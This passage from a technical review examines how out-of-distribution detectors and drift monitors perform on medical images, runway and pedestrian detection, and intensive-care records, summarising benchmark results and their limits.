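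The table combines the contamination figures from Bitterwolf and colleagues with recent results from Rozumnyi and colleagues, who ran 21 detectors on one strong classifier. They set the thresholds to let 95% of normal images through. Each row gives the result for the best detector on that dataset.

| OOD test set | Images with a familiar object | OOD images missed |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% |
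| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| NINCO | removed by hand | 16.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% |
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% |
| ImageNet-1k-OOD | 32.1% | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | removed by hand | 65.0% |

With the same classifier and the same normal images, the miss rate ranges from about 1% to 65% depending on the out-of-distribution data. Even these figures are optimistic, because the tester picks the detector after seeing the results. Seven different detectors each came first on at least one of the 15 sets that Rozumnyi and colleagues compared.

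The images in the last row come from ImageNet's own validation set. Experts had recently rechecked all 50,000 images in that set and left 2,597 without a class. Rozumnyi and colleagues established that 655 of these show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish labelled "electric ray" in ImageNet. Because these images were collected in the same way as the normal ones, incidental differences give a detector little help. But they are unusually hard, because people had already mistaken them for familiar classes and more than half show a close relative of one. A deployed system would presumably meet plenty of easier cases.

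### From photographs to tissue

Detectors can do even worse when the normal data changes too. In *SABRE*, Wisell and Sekeh (2026) tested nine detectors on photographs and on microscope images of tissue. All nine used CLIP, a network that turns images and captions into comparable lists of numbers. In the main tissue test, five types of bowel tissue counted as normal and three withheld types counted as OOD, with 250 images in each group. The table gives the AUROC for four of the detectors. Concept matching compares an image with the names of the known classes.

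| Detector | Wildlife photographs | Bowel tissue | Bowel tissue, other patients and scanners | Stomach tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 0.879 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.405 |
| Energy | 0.985 | 0.436 | 0.677 | 0.514 |
| Concept matching | 0.977 | 0.312 | 0.372 | 0.399 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.931 | 0.796 | 0.708 | 0.535 |

An AUROC of 0.299 means that the detector rated the normal image as more unusual than the out-of-distribution image in 70% of pairs, which is much worse than guessing. A hospital that chose the energy score because it did best on wildlife images would have got a detector that did slightly worse than guessing on bowel tissue.

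The Mahalanobis distance still worked on both sets of bowel images but not on stomach tissue, where none of the nine detectors did much better than chance. The size of the reversal depended on the network. With a larger version of CLIP, the worst detector on the main bowel test scored about 0.50, which is no better than chance but not reversed. A network trained on biomedical images improved every detector, although those based on confidence remained the weakest.

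Wisell and Sekeh's remedy is to test the detectors on a small labelled sample from the new setting. If a detector's AUROC on that sample is *A*, its weight in the combined score is:

*w* = max(0, 2*A* − 1)

SABRE weights each detector by its AUROC on a labelled sample. A detector with an AUROC of 0.796 gets a weight of 0.59, and one with 0.299 gets zero. Three language-model agents manage this process and decide which detectors to run on each image. On bowel tissue, the system reached an AUROC of 0.763, close to the 0.799 of the best single detector. Choosing detectors at random with the same weights gave 0.766, so the improvement came from the labelled sample, not from the agents' choices.

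That sample is also the weak point, because it includes examples of the same three withheld tissue types that the system has to detect. A hospital could collect such a sample for problems it already knows about, but not for a disease that nobody has seen yet.

### Red ink and black ink

Detection can vary a great deal within one kind of image. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* examines classifiers that judge whether a skin lesion is malignant. The researchers trained the classifiers on photographs without ink marks or colour charts, then tested whether 40 detectors would flag photographs that had either. They tried 3,795 settings in all and repeated the training from 25 random starting points.

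Most detectors did better when an ink mark was similar in colour to the lesion. For example, the Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black. Researchers usually assume the opposite, that an OOD input becomes easier to detect as it becomes less like the training data.

Photographs with red and black marks might differ in other ways, so the researchers also recoloured the charts digitally and changed nothing else. The gap remained for most detectors. In a second experiment, the researchers trained classifiers to recognize enlarged hearts, which appear bright on chest X-rays, and added small squares as the unfamiliar objects. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images, dark squares became easier to detect.

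This probably happens because the Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to deviations in features that already varied widely in the training data. The researchers found that changes in a mark's colour mostly affected such features, so a black mark can get a lower score than a red one.

Feature-based detectors lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC when the colour was dissimilar, while confidence-based detectors lost 1.5 points. The best feature-based detectors still performed better on the real colour charts, reaching an AUROC of 0.95 or more even for dissimilar colours, while no confidence-based detector exceeded 0.77. The ink marks also reduced the classifier's accuracy, by 20 points for purple ink and 9 points for black ink.

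Randomly varying the colours during training helped some detectors and hurt others, and strong variation lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points. Removing the five combinations of features most sensitive to the marks' colour worked better. The researchers found these combinations using colour charts, and removing them also reduced the gap for ink. However, the researchers needed examples of unfamiliar objects to find the combinations, much as SABRE needs its labelled sample.

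### Shifts towards a known subgroup

Some shifts contain no unfamiliar inputs. A hospital might test a classifier on adults of all ages and then use it mainly on elderly patients. If the classifier is less accurate for the elderly, its overall accuracy will fall, even though each patient resembles people in the test data. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2022) calls this a subgroup shift.

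Researchers demonstrated the problem with handwritten digits and ODIN, a refined version of the softmax baseline. They first trained a classifier on every digit except 5 and showed it only fives. ODIN flagged 80% of them, with an AUROC of 0.96. They then trained a classifier on all ten digits and again showed it only fives. This was also a drastic shift, from about one five in ten images to all fives, but ODIN flagged just 4% of the images, with an AUROC of 0.44. That is slightly less than the 5% of ordinary digits it flags by design.

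A better per-input detector would not solve the problem of a changing patient mix, because it scores each patient separately. Suppose it flags 6% of elderly patients and 5% of younger ones. If the elderly share of patients rises from 20% to 80%, the overall share flagged rises only from 5.2% to 5.8%, which staff would be unlikely to notice. The detector would still be working correctly, since none of these patients is out-of-distribution.

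A drift test can find such a shift. Koch and colleagues also worked with tissue images from several hospitals, and increased the share of images from one hospital where their tumour classifier did worse. They report that they could reliably detect subgroup shifts with a version of maximum mean discrepancy that learns its own measure of similarity. The test learns this measure using data from before and after the shift, so somebody must first collect enough new cases. If staff already suspect that age is the problem, plotting patients' ages would be simpler. The test is useful when nobody has recorded, or thought of, the characteristic that matters.

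### Do detectors measure the wrong thing?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that the failures of per-input detectors are not a series of separate flaws waiting for better formulas. The argument begins with what a detector should estimate, which is the probability that an input *x* came from some other distribution. By Bayes' rule, ranking inputs by that probability is the same as ranking them by the ratio:

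*p*(*x* | OOD) / *p*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the density of *x* in the training distribution. A classifier trained only on normal data gives no information about the numerator, so detectors have to use distance from the training data or uncertainty about the label instead.

Distance-based detection fails when the network never learned the relevant features, as with the one that could barely tell dogs from cats. To find out how often this happens, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the features of both normal and OOD images, which a real detector's designers could not do. Even so, the classifier could not fully separate the two groups in the harder tests. When it used features from the largest network, which had learned from internet-scale data, its AUROC was still more than 5 percentage points below perfect. The researchers call this shortfall irreducible, though a more flexible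 classifier might have found differences that the simple one missed.

A model can be uncertain about normal inputs and confident about OOD ones, so its uncertainty can mislead a detector. If a normal photograph shows several ImageNet objects, the classifier has good reason to be unsure which label to give. When the researchers compared only such photographs with OOD ones, the AUROC was around 0.6. They also tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Detectors based on its uncertainty missed more than 92% of the inputs from two other datasets. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of the two datasets uses the same task and labels, so the model may have been right to be confident.

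The paper then examines the usual fixes. Training the classifier to be unsure about a sample of outliers improved detection on most benchmarks, but it reduced accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by over 10%. Another fix is to add an "anything else" class. The researchers trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Ensembles try to capture the uncertainty that comes from limited data, which shrinks as the training set grows, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as likely. Detection does improve with larger networks, but slowly.

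A generative model estimates only *p*(*x*), which is half of the ratio. The paper illustrates this with inputs that are single numbers. Normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that describes the normal inputs perfectly gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because it also gives very low numbers high OOD scores. A very inaccurate model, centred far below 0, gives 0.92, because its OOD score rises with the number. It is the better detector only because the OOD inputs happen to lie on the high side, which can't be learned from normal data alone.

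Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested networks that compare images with text, and the results support one part of this argument and complicate another. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the best of these networks missed 72% of the OOD images when it had only the names of the 1,000 familiar classes. Adding about 19,600 names of similar things, suggested by a language model, reduced this to 51%. With the correct names of the 522 outside classes, it missed only 6%. The network's features therefore did distinguish nearly all the images, but the detector lacked information about what to look for. Nobody would have the correct list in advance, which is the paper's point about the missing half of the ratio.

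Benchmark flaws account for some of the paper's other evidence. It reports that detectors based on logits did no better than chance on the "striped" category of Textures. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that images in this category often show a zebra, which is an ImageNet class. The classifier should have been confident on those images.

The argument seems right that no detector built only from normal data can be reliable against every kind of OOD input. Such detectors can still be useful if the unfamiliar inputs that actually arrive tend to have unusual distances or make the classifier unsure, which is most likely when those inputs are very different from the training data.

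### Images of entirely the wrong kind

A clinic's software for examining retinal photographs may receive a picture of the outside of the eye, or even a chest X-ray, and still return a diagnosis. Such images are comparatively easy to catch. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical software company VUNO, tested two filters for them on 61,143 images. One was a neural network, and the other was a set of decision trees that used 39 simple measurements, such as how round the bright area is and whether the corners are dark.

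Both filters reached an AUROC of 1.000. On an external test set of 15,234 images, the simple filter was 99.9% accurate at its lowest resolution, and it took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor. A clinic that wants to keep X-rays out of its retinal software has little reason to use anything more complicated.

The researchers trained these filters on non-retinal images as well as retinal ones, an advantage that most detectors lack. The filters are versions of the "anything else" class, and they work because the wrong images that a clinic might upload are fairly predictable. The paper lists the external test's skin and endoscopy collections among its training sources, so that test was not fully independent. The filters also accept any standard colour photograph of a retina, so they offer no protection against a retinal disease that the diagnostic software was never trained to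 recognise.

General-purpose detectors can't necessarily take over this job. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested them on artificial images meant to be easy to detect, some resembling the output of a faulty camera. Many detectors did poorly, including some that did well on natural photographs.

Results from pathology show more clearly how performance changes as the OOD inputs become more similar to the normal ones. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced ZIO, a detector built on networks already trained on pathology slides and reports. ZIO compares each new slide with the names of the known diagnoses, in this case the two most common types of lung cancer, and with one example slide of each. The whole-slide version had an AUROC of 0.9996 for slides with a different chemical stain, between 0.94 and 0.99 for cancers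 of other organs, about 0.97 for non-cancerous lung conditions, and 0.87 for rare lung cancers.

ZIO outperformed 40 existing detectors that used the same networks, the best of which scored about 0.80 on the rare lung cancers. ZIO's designers ran the comparison, so other groups may find a smaller advantage. A detector with a high AUROC can also miss many cases. ZIO's AUROC was 0.94 for one set of uterine cancers, but it missed 38% of them at a threshold that accepted 95% of the normal slides.

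## Does an alarm mean that the system is failing?

An alarm from a drift test means that the data have probably changed. The model may not use whatever changed, and even if its outputs move, they may be no less accurate than before. Badea and colleagues therefore ask separately whether the data have changed, whether the model uses what changed, and whether its results get worse.

A hospital can answer the first two questions from its images and its model. The third requires true outcomes, which usually arrive late. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that raises the model's expected loss (its average penalty for errors) too far above the normal level.

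### Thirty ways to alter an X-ray

Badea and colleagues tested two public chest X-ray classifiers on images from a collection that neither had been trained on. They altered the images in ten ways, such as changing the brightness, blurring, rotating or blocking out the centre, each at three strengths. For each of the 30 alterations, they ran two drift tests based on maximum mean discrepancy, comparing 200 reference images with 200 altered ones. One test used the classifier's internal features, compressed from 1,024 numbers per image to 64, and the other used its logits for five findings, including an enlarged heart.

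Across both classifiers, the feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. On unaltered images, each raised an alarm only 3% to 7% of the time. The gap could mean that the output monitor missed important changes, or that the feature monitor reacted to changes that don't affect the classifier. To show that the second can happen, the researchers constructed a change that could not affect the classifier's outputs.

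The last step of such a classifier multiplies the features *h* by a table of weights *W* and adds constants *b*:

*z* = *Wh* + *b*

If a change δ to the features satisfies *W*δ = 0, the logits stay the same: *W*(*h* + δ) + *b* = *Wh* + *W*δ + *b* = *Wh* + *b*. For example, if there are two features and one logit, *z* = 2*h*₁ + *h*₂, a scan with features 3 and 1 has a logit of 7. Adding 1 to the first feature and subtracting 2 from the second gives 4 and −1, and the logit is still 7. With 1,024 features and five logits, the features can move in 1,019 independent directions without changing the logits.

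Badea and colleagues also made a stricter version, which preserved all 18 of each classifier's outputs. They applied it at three sizes to both classifiers. The feature monitor flagged all six cases and the output monitor flagged none. Some of the ordinary image alterations moved the features further than these changes did.

The algebra proves that a correct alarm can have no bearing on the results, but it doesn't prove that real alarms are usually like this. The 30 image alterations give some evidence about that. In a typical one, 86% to 87% of the squared change in the features lay in directions that don't affect the five logits. The remaining 13% or so was about 26 times the share expected from a random change, so the alterations tended to affect features that the classifier uses.

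The feature monitor can also miss shifts that the output monitor detects. When the researchers moved the logits directly in two further classifiers, the output monitor detected all four of the larger shifts, which also made the predictions worse, while the feature monitor detected none. Compressing the features can hide a change completely. The feature monitor raised no alarms when the researchers moved the original classifiers' features only in directions that the compression discards.

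### What counts as worse

Badea and colleagues mainly measured harm with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for sick, 0 for healthy). They tested whether each monitor's signal could predict how much an alteration would worsen this score. They fitted the prediction on nine kinds of alteration in one classifier, then tested it on the tenth kind in the other.

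The best signal was how far the average predicted probabilities had moved. Its typical error in predicting harm was 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for always guessing the average. Neither of the two signals based on compressed features beat that guess.

The ranking changed when harm meant a loss of AUROC. A feature signal then had 43% less error than guessing, while the average probability had 63% more. This comparison was exploratory, but the Brier score and AUROC can disagree. Suppose a classifier gives a sick patient a probability of 0.6 and a healthy one 0.3, and a brighter scanner raises both by 0.2. The Brier score worsens from 0.125 to 0.145. The AUROC doesn't change, because the sick patient still ranks higher. A hospital that uses the scores to decide whose scan to read first would still read them in the same order, but one that treats everyone above 0.45 would now treat the healthy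 patient.

The study has two important limits. All 30 shifts were artificial, and none reproduced a real change of scanner, patients or hospital routine. The two main classifiers also had average AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the study's own minimum of 0.75. The researchers kept them but narrowed their claims. The two further classifiers met the minimum, and their feature monitors also flagged all six changes that left the outputs the same. It follows from the algebra that these changes don't affect the outputs, however good the classifier is. But the results on predicting harm depend on the classifier's quality, so they may not apply to a good clinical system.

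### Two hospitals with different scanners

Real shifts can also be large and harmless. For example, Kore and colleagues' COVID-19 alarm went off while overall accuracy hardly changed. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison. The study used a model that classifies small tissue images as tumour or normal by comparing them with written descriptions. The reference images came from three hospitals that shared one type of scanner, and the new ones came from two other hospitals, each with a different scanner.

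By two common measures, images from both new hospitals differed from the reference set about 25 times as much as random batches from that set did. The model's AUROC fell by about 0.25 at one hospital but rose by 0.03 to 0.06 at the other. The Mahalanobis distance was about twice as large at the hospital where the model did well, so staff using it to find the failure would have looked at the wrong hospital.

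Guan and Zhou then computed a confidence index from the predicted tumour probabilities *p*:

index = 2 × average of |*p* − 0.5|

The index is 0 if the model gives every image a probability of 0.5, and 1 if the model is always certain. It fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the hospital where the model got worse, and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the other. This pattern held in all 40 batches, but 20 came from each hospital, so the study effectively has two cases. Each batch also contained equal numbers of tumour and normal images. In practice the mix can change, and the index could change just because a hospital began to see more easy cases.

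### Predicting errors instead of novelty

Per-input detectors face the same problem. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a runtime monitor should identify inputs on which the model is wrong, whether or not they are unusual. This target is unambiguous because anyone with the labels can count the errors, whereas the boundary of a distribution is unclear. When the researchers brightened the photographs given to one classifier, its accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%, but nobody can say at which step the images became OOD.

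A model may classify an unusual input correctly, in which case an OOD detector rejects a good answer. It may also misclassify an ordinary input, which even a perfect OOD detector would accept. To measure the effect of this mismatch, Guérin and colleagues used the benchmark's labels to simulate a perfect detector and tested it on 27 OOD datasets, with two networks for each. Even when the OOD images belonged to entirely new classes, which the network could not classify correctly, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. It did worse on altered images and on images designed to fool the network.

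The 7% depends on the benchmark's mix of images, and a deployed system would probably do much worse. Suppose a classifier is 94% accurate on ordinary images and always wrong on new classes. With 10,000 images of each kind, it makes 600 errors on ordinary images and 10,000 on new classes, so a perfect OOD detector finds 94% of all errors. With 10,000 ordinary images and only 100 from new classes, the same detector finds 100 of 700 errors, or 14%.

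Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that their ranking on OOD detection didn't match their ranking on finding errors. They suggest defining what is normal using only the training examples that the network gets right. For one detector, this raised the share of errors found from 75% to 77% with almost no loss of precision.

An OOD detector still has one advantage, since it may respond to problems that are new to the error monitor. Tests on aircraft landing and pedestrian detection measure the benefits and drawbacks of each approach.

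### Runways

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* compares three monitors for a system that finds the runway in a camera image. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the operational design domain. The OOD monitor measures four simple properties of the image, such as brightness and the number of edges, and rejects images with extreme values. The error monitor checks whether the network's internal numbers fall within the range seen in its correct detections.

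The network made an error on about 20% of 2,212 simulated images of runways that it had not trained on. The table scales the results to 1,000 images, with errors on 202 of them. The last column gives the calculated number of errors a monitor would catch if it rejected the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Good images rejected | Errors caught by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
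| Design domain | 46 | 159 | 41 |
| OOD | 41 | 150 | 39 |
| Error | 40 | 66 | 21 |
| All three | 97 | 311 | 82 |

The OOD monitor did barely better than chance on these images, while the error monitor caught about twice as many errors as chance would. Together, the three monitors caught nearly half of the errors but also rejected 311 good images, which the researchers consider too many for a safety-critical system.

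They then corrupted the images with blur, fog, noise and other effects. With the heaviest noise, the network failed on 816 images in 1,000. The error monitor caught only 47 of these failures. The OOD monitor caught all 816, but it did so by rejecting every image, including the 184 that the network got right. In the thickest fog, the network failed on 293 images in 1,000, yet the OOD monitor rejected 947. The researchers defend this as a precaution, arguing that such conditions are rare. That seems reasonable if the pilot can take over easily, but much less so if the system keeps switching itself off in weather it handles fairly well.

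The error monitor may be weak here because it relies on the internal numbers of the same network that the noise disrupts. The OOD monitor examines the image separately, so it can still recognize an obviously bad one. In the study, the OOD monitor therefore runs first, and the error monitor handles the less obvious cases.

### Missed pedestrians

An error monitor can do much better if it learns from labelled failures. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch built one for a network that finds people in photographs, described in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026). They marked an image as unsafe if the network missed anyone in it. Their monitor compares the network's internal features with a description of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision model. It learns from examples to make the two similar for safe images and different for unsafe ones.

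On 2,693 ordinary test photographs, the monitor separated safe images from unsafe ones with an AUROC of 0.93. Three standard OOD detectors scored between 0.52 and 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Without a monitor, the network detected 64.3% of the people. With a 5% false alarm rate, it detected 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with about 65% in those that the OOD detectors accepted. The monitor only withholds images and doesn't find the people the network missed, so a vehicle would still need another safe way to respond.

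The new monitor had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from labelled failures, unlike the OOD detectors. A simpler monitor that had the same labels and used only DINO's features reached 69.1%, so the labels alone don't explain the improvement. But a monitor that learns from past failures is strongest on ordinary inputs and loses much of its lead on unfamiliar ones. Across six unfamiliar kinds of image, including drawings, tattoos and bad weather, the network found 29.1% of people without a monitor, 34.2% with the new monitor and 32.8% with the best OOD detector. On sketches, two of the OOD detectors did better than the new monitor.

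Even a real error may be harmless. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) distinguishes a missed object from a hazardous miss, such as failing to see a stopped car directly ahead. In the paper's example, the tracking software loses a car only after nine consecutive missed detections, and a crash would take five more misses. In tests on real driving images, two common types of monitor were no better than a random monitor at catching missed objects.

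Hazardous misses occurred in about one image in 200. A neural-network monitor caught most of them but wrongly rejected 77% of images. Salvi and colleagues' own monitor wrongly rejected only 3%, but it caught none of the hazardous misses. They attribute this to the small number of hazards left in the conditions they had already selected as reliable. With so few cases, the test is too small to show which monitor is safer. It also doesn't show how such misses contribute to crashes.

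### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods try to answer the third question directly, by estimating a model's accuracy on new data before the true outcomes arrive.

One approach is to reweight old results to match the new population. Suppose a classifier is right for 95% of younger patients and 80% of elderly ones. If 20% of patients are elderly, its overall accuracy is 92%. If that share rises to 80%, the estimated accuracy falls to 83%. This estimate requires no newly labeled scans, but as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, it assumes that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has not changed.

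Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a model's confidence to estimate its error rate on unlabelled data. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of labelled reference scans. They find the confidence level that 10% of those scans fall below, say 0.7. If 25% of next month's scans fall below 0.7, they estimate an error rate of 25%. In their tests on image and language datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

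A third method measures disagreement between versions of a model. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) train a model whose last layer can vary slightly, and draw many versions of it that all fit the training data reasonably well. For each batch of patients, they find the version that disagrees most often with the main model. If this disagreement stays below 8% in 95 out of 100 normal batches, for example, a batch with 15% disagreement raises an alarm. In replay tests, including one on hospital records where the model predicted death within 14 days, they report few false alarms on harmless shifts and detection of harmful shifts that is competitive with other methods.

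All these methods fail when the model is confidently wrong. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that confidence can stop tracking accuracy after a shift, and that agreement can even rise while the predictions are consistently wrong.

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem in general. Without further assumptions, one can work out a model's accuracy from the new inputs only if those inputs also determine how inputs now relate to outcomes. In an invented example, a classifier marks every hazy scan as positive and every clear one as negative. Last month, 180 of 1,000 patients had hazy scans. This month 260 do, and nobody yet knows which patients are ill.

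| | Hazy, ill | Hazy, healthy | Clear, ill | Clear, healthy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last month | 90 | 90 | 10 | 810 | 90% |
| This month, if covariate shift | 130 | 130 | 9 | 731 | 86% |
| This month, if prevalence shift | 180 | 80 | 20 | 720 | 90% |

Under covariate shift, half of the patients with hazy scans are still ill, so the classifier makes more errors. Under prevalence shift, the disease has become twice as common and the accuracy stays the same. The scans are identical in both cases. If concept drift is also possible, the accuracy could be almost anything. Collecting more scans doesn't help, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out, because it only makes the 26% estimate more precise.

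Label-free estimates can still be useful when staff have good reason to believe one explanation, for example because they know an elderly-care ward has just opened. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested a monitor for models that make predictions from tables of data. In one artificial test, the researchers either rotated the boundary between two classes, which made the model wrong, or moved the inputs along the boundary, which did not. The monitor raised no alarm when the inputs moved a little, but it did when they moved further, even though those moves were also harmless. It also raised false alarms on a minority of harmless shifts in other datasets, which the researchers regard as a realistic limit for this kind of monitor without labels.

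### Re-testing after a harmless shift

A hospital has reason to investigate an alarm even when the system's outputs haven't changed, because nobody knows a shift is harmless until they have checked. The hospital accepted the system because of its accuracy on earlier data, and Garg and colleagues note that such an estimate is no longer valid once the distribution shifts. Stable outputs don't make the estimate valid again, because they can't rule out concept drift.

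The appropriate response is milder than for a known failure. Badea and colleagues recommend that staff investigate the scanner settings, image processing and routing after such an alarm, but not withdraw or roll back the model without further evidence. They also warn that a change the model ignores today may matter after an update or when somebody adds a new output. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) says that recent methods for detecting harmful shifts lack a plan for what to do after an alarm.

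Re-testing requires newly labelled scans, and a very sensitive monitor could trigger it constantly. Badea and colleagues' feature monitor flagged 90% of even the mildest alterations. A check on 200 scans would measure an accuracy of 90% to within about 4 percentage points, which is enough to reveal a collapse but not a fall from 90% to 88%. Halving the margin of error would take more than 800 scans, so a hospital has to decide in advance how large a decline it needs to find.

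## What do detectors find when they are run over past hospital data?

COVID-19 caused a real shift in hospital images at a known date, so researchers could test detectors on the stored images. Kore and colleagues used 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 adults, taken between January 2016 and December 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario.

The collection was tidier than what a working X-ray department produces. The researchers started with 527,887 images and removed side views, images with incomplete records and any image that didn't come from the ten most-used machines. A live detector might have had to handle some of the images they removed.

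### The first wave in Ontario

The classifier was a public network that scores X-rays for 14 findings. Kore and colleagues used 10,000 images from early 2016 to adapt it to the hospital group. Their drift test used an autoencoder to compress each X-ray to 512 numbers, appended the classifier's 14 outputs, and compared batches by maximum mean discrepancy. Each test compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from a later one, with a 30-day gap between them. When the pandemic kept patients away, the researchers lengthened the period until they had 500 images.

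The test flagged both the start and the end of the first wave, each after a delay. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the findings, stayed roughly level throughout.

The delay arises partly because a 30-day batch still contains many ordinary X-rays when an outbreak has just begun. The reference batch also moves forward in time, so a return to normal counts as a shift. This would make slow change hard to detect, since the test compares each month only with a slightly earlier one. Kore and colleagues did not correct for repeated testing, so a hospital running the test monthly at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm every 20 months.

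### Two readings of the same alarm

Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect changes in the data. They think the drift test detected an important change that the AUROC missed. But the test may instead have flagged a change that did no measured harm, in which case a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have been right to carry on.

The study can't settle this, because it measured harm with an average across 14 findings, which can hide a large drop in one of them. If all 14 had an AUROC of 0.80 and pneumonia's dropped to 0.66, the average would fall only to 0.79. When the researchers simulated a shift towards patients from one hospital site, the overall scores changed by less than 3%, while the scores for individual findings changed more. Tracking each finding separately would be more sensitive, but the researchers found it very noisy.

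The labels are another weak point. A program extracted them from the radiologists' written reports, and COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so failing to recognize it could not lower the classifier's measured performance. A shift can also distort such labels. Kore and colleagues mention research showing that doctors write more negatively about obese patients, so a rise in obesity among the patients might cause errors in a program that reads their notes. Reports from the spring of 2020 may have caused similar errors.

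Whichever reading is right, the alarm added no new information, since radiologists could already see the change. The episode is mainly useful for checking that the test reacts to a large, real shift. The case for running such a test continuously is that it could help a hospital decide when to pay for fresh labels. Kore and colleagues accept that a hospital with prompt and perfect labels would not need the test for safety.

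### How many more men?

The pandemic was an unusually large shift. To study milder ones, Kore and colleagues mixed extra patients of one kind into the new batch. They describe a batch as having a 40% increase in men when 40% of it is added men and the other 60% has the usual mix. If half of the patients are normally men, men make up 70% of that batch.

With 4,000 images in each batch, the combined test raised an alarm only when the increase was that large. With 500, it raised none at any strength tested. The COVID-19 alarm came from batches of 500, so the pandemic must have altered the X-rays far more than these changes in the sex ratio did.

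Sensitivity also varied with patients' age. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but patients over 65 had to increase by 30%. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers defined an increase. Young adults made up only 6% of the patients, so the 5% increase raised their share to almost 11%. Patients over 65 already made up 62%, and the 30% increase raised their share to 73%. In percentage points, the second change is about two and a half times as large as the first, even though 30% is six times 5%.

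The test was better at detecting extra inpatients than extra outpatients, even though inpatients were 57% of the total and outpatients 19%. Rarity alone therefore does not explain why some groups were easier to detect. Kore and colleagues could not account for the pattern. They worry that a hospital relying on such a test would get earlier warning about some groups of patients than about others.

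### Retinal photographs

A different test needed fewer images, at least for drastic shifts. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) used 130,486 retinal photographs of 31,805 patients, collected in California. The researchers trained a classifier to grade diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. It detected 66% of the cases that needed a referral, but the figure ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups. The 50% figure is uncertain because that group had only 261 test images. The researchers say the classifier is not fit for clinical use as it stands, and that they built it to show that a change in the mix of patients could matter.

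They then compared three drift tests on simulated shifts. The best one trains a second network to classify images as coming from the old batch or the new one. If the network does better than chance on images left out of its training, the batches differ. All three tests had false alarm rates close to the intended 5%.

With 500 training images and 500 test images from each period, this test always detected a switch to photographs of merely adequate quality or to patients with other eye diseases. It needed only 150 images from each period to detect a switch to photographs too poor to interpret. A switch to only female patients was much harder to detect. Even with 30,000 training images, the test detected it only 79% of the time.

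Missing that last shift would have done little harm, because the classifier found 66% of referable cases in both sexes. The shift towards patients with other eye diseases is harder to judge. The classifier's accuracy on the referral decision was lower for these patients (90%, compared with 94% for the rest), but it found more of their referable cases (82%, compared with 58%). That change might be welcome in a screening programme where the main concern is missed disease.

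These detection rates are optimistic for ordinary use because in most of the simulations, every image in the new batch came from one subgroup. When the researchers instead raised the proportion of low-quality images, all the tests detected the shift less often. The best test also has to learn from images taken after the change. A clinic that takes 20 photographs a day would need ten working weeks to collect 1,000. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the classifier's outputs avoids that wait because it needs no new training images, but it detected most kinds of shift less reliably.

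Koch's earlier work on subgroup shifts favoured a version of maximum mean discrepancy that learns its own measure of similarity, but in this study that test did worse than the second network. With 1,000 training images and 500 test images from each period, it detected the shift in image quality 42% of the time, while the second network detected it every time.

### Unusual patients in intensive care

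Researchers in Amsterdam have spent several years testing whether per-input detectors can identify which patient's prediction to distrust, something drift tests do not show. They use patient records, which consist of measurements such as heart rate and blood pH.

The first results were poor. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) used data from patients' first 48 hours in intensive care to train models that predict whether they would die in hospital. The data covered 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital and 38,072 at hospitals across the United States. Most of the models predicted deaths well, with an AUROC of about 0.84. The researchers then left one group of patients out of the training data and checked whether the models were less certain about that group. The groups they tested were newborns, ethnic groups, each sex, emergency admissions and patients with conditions such as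 epilepsy. The models were reliably less certain only about newborns.

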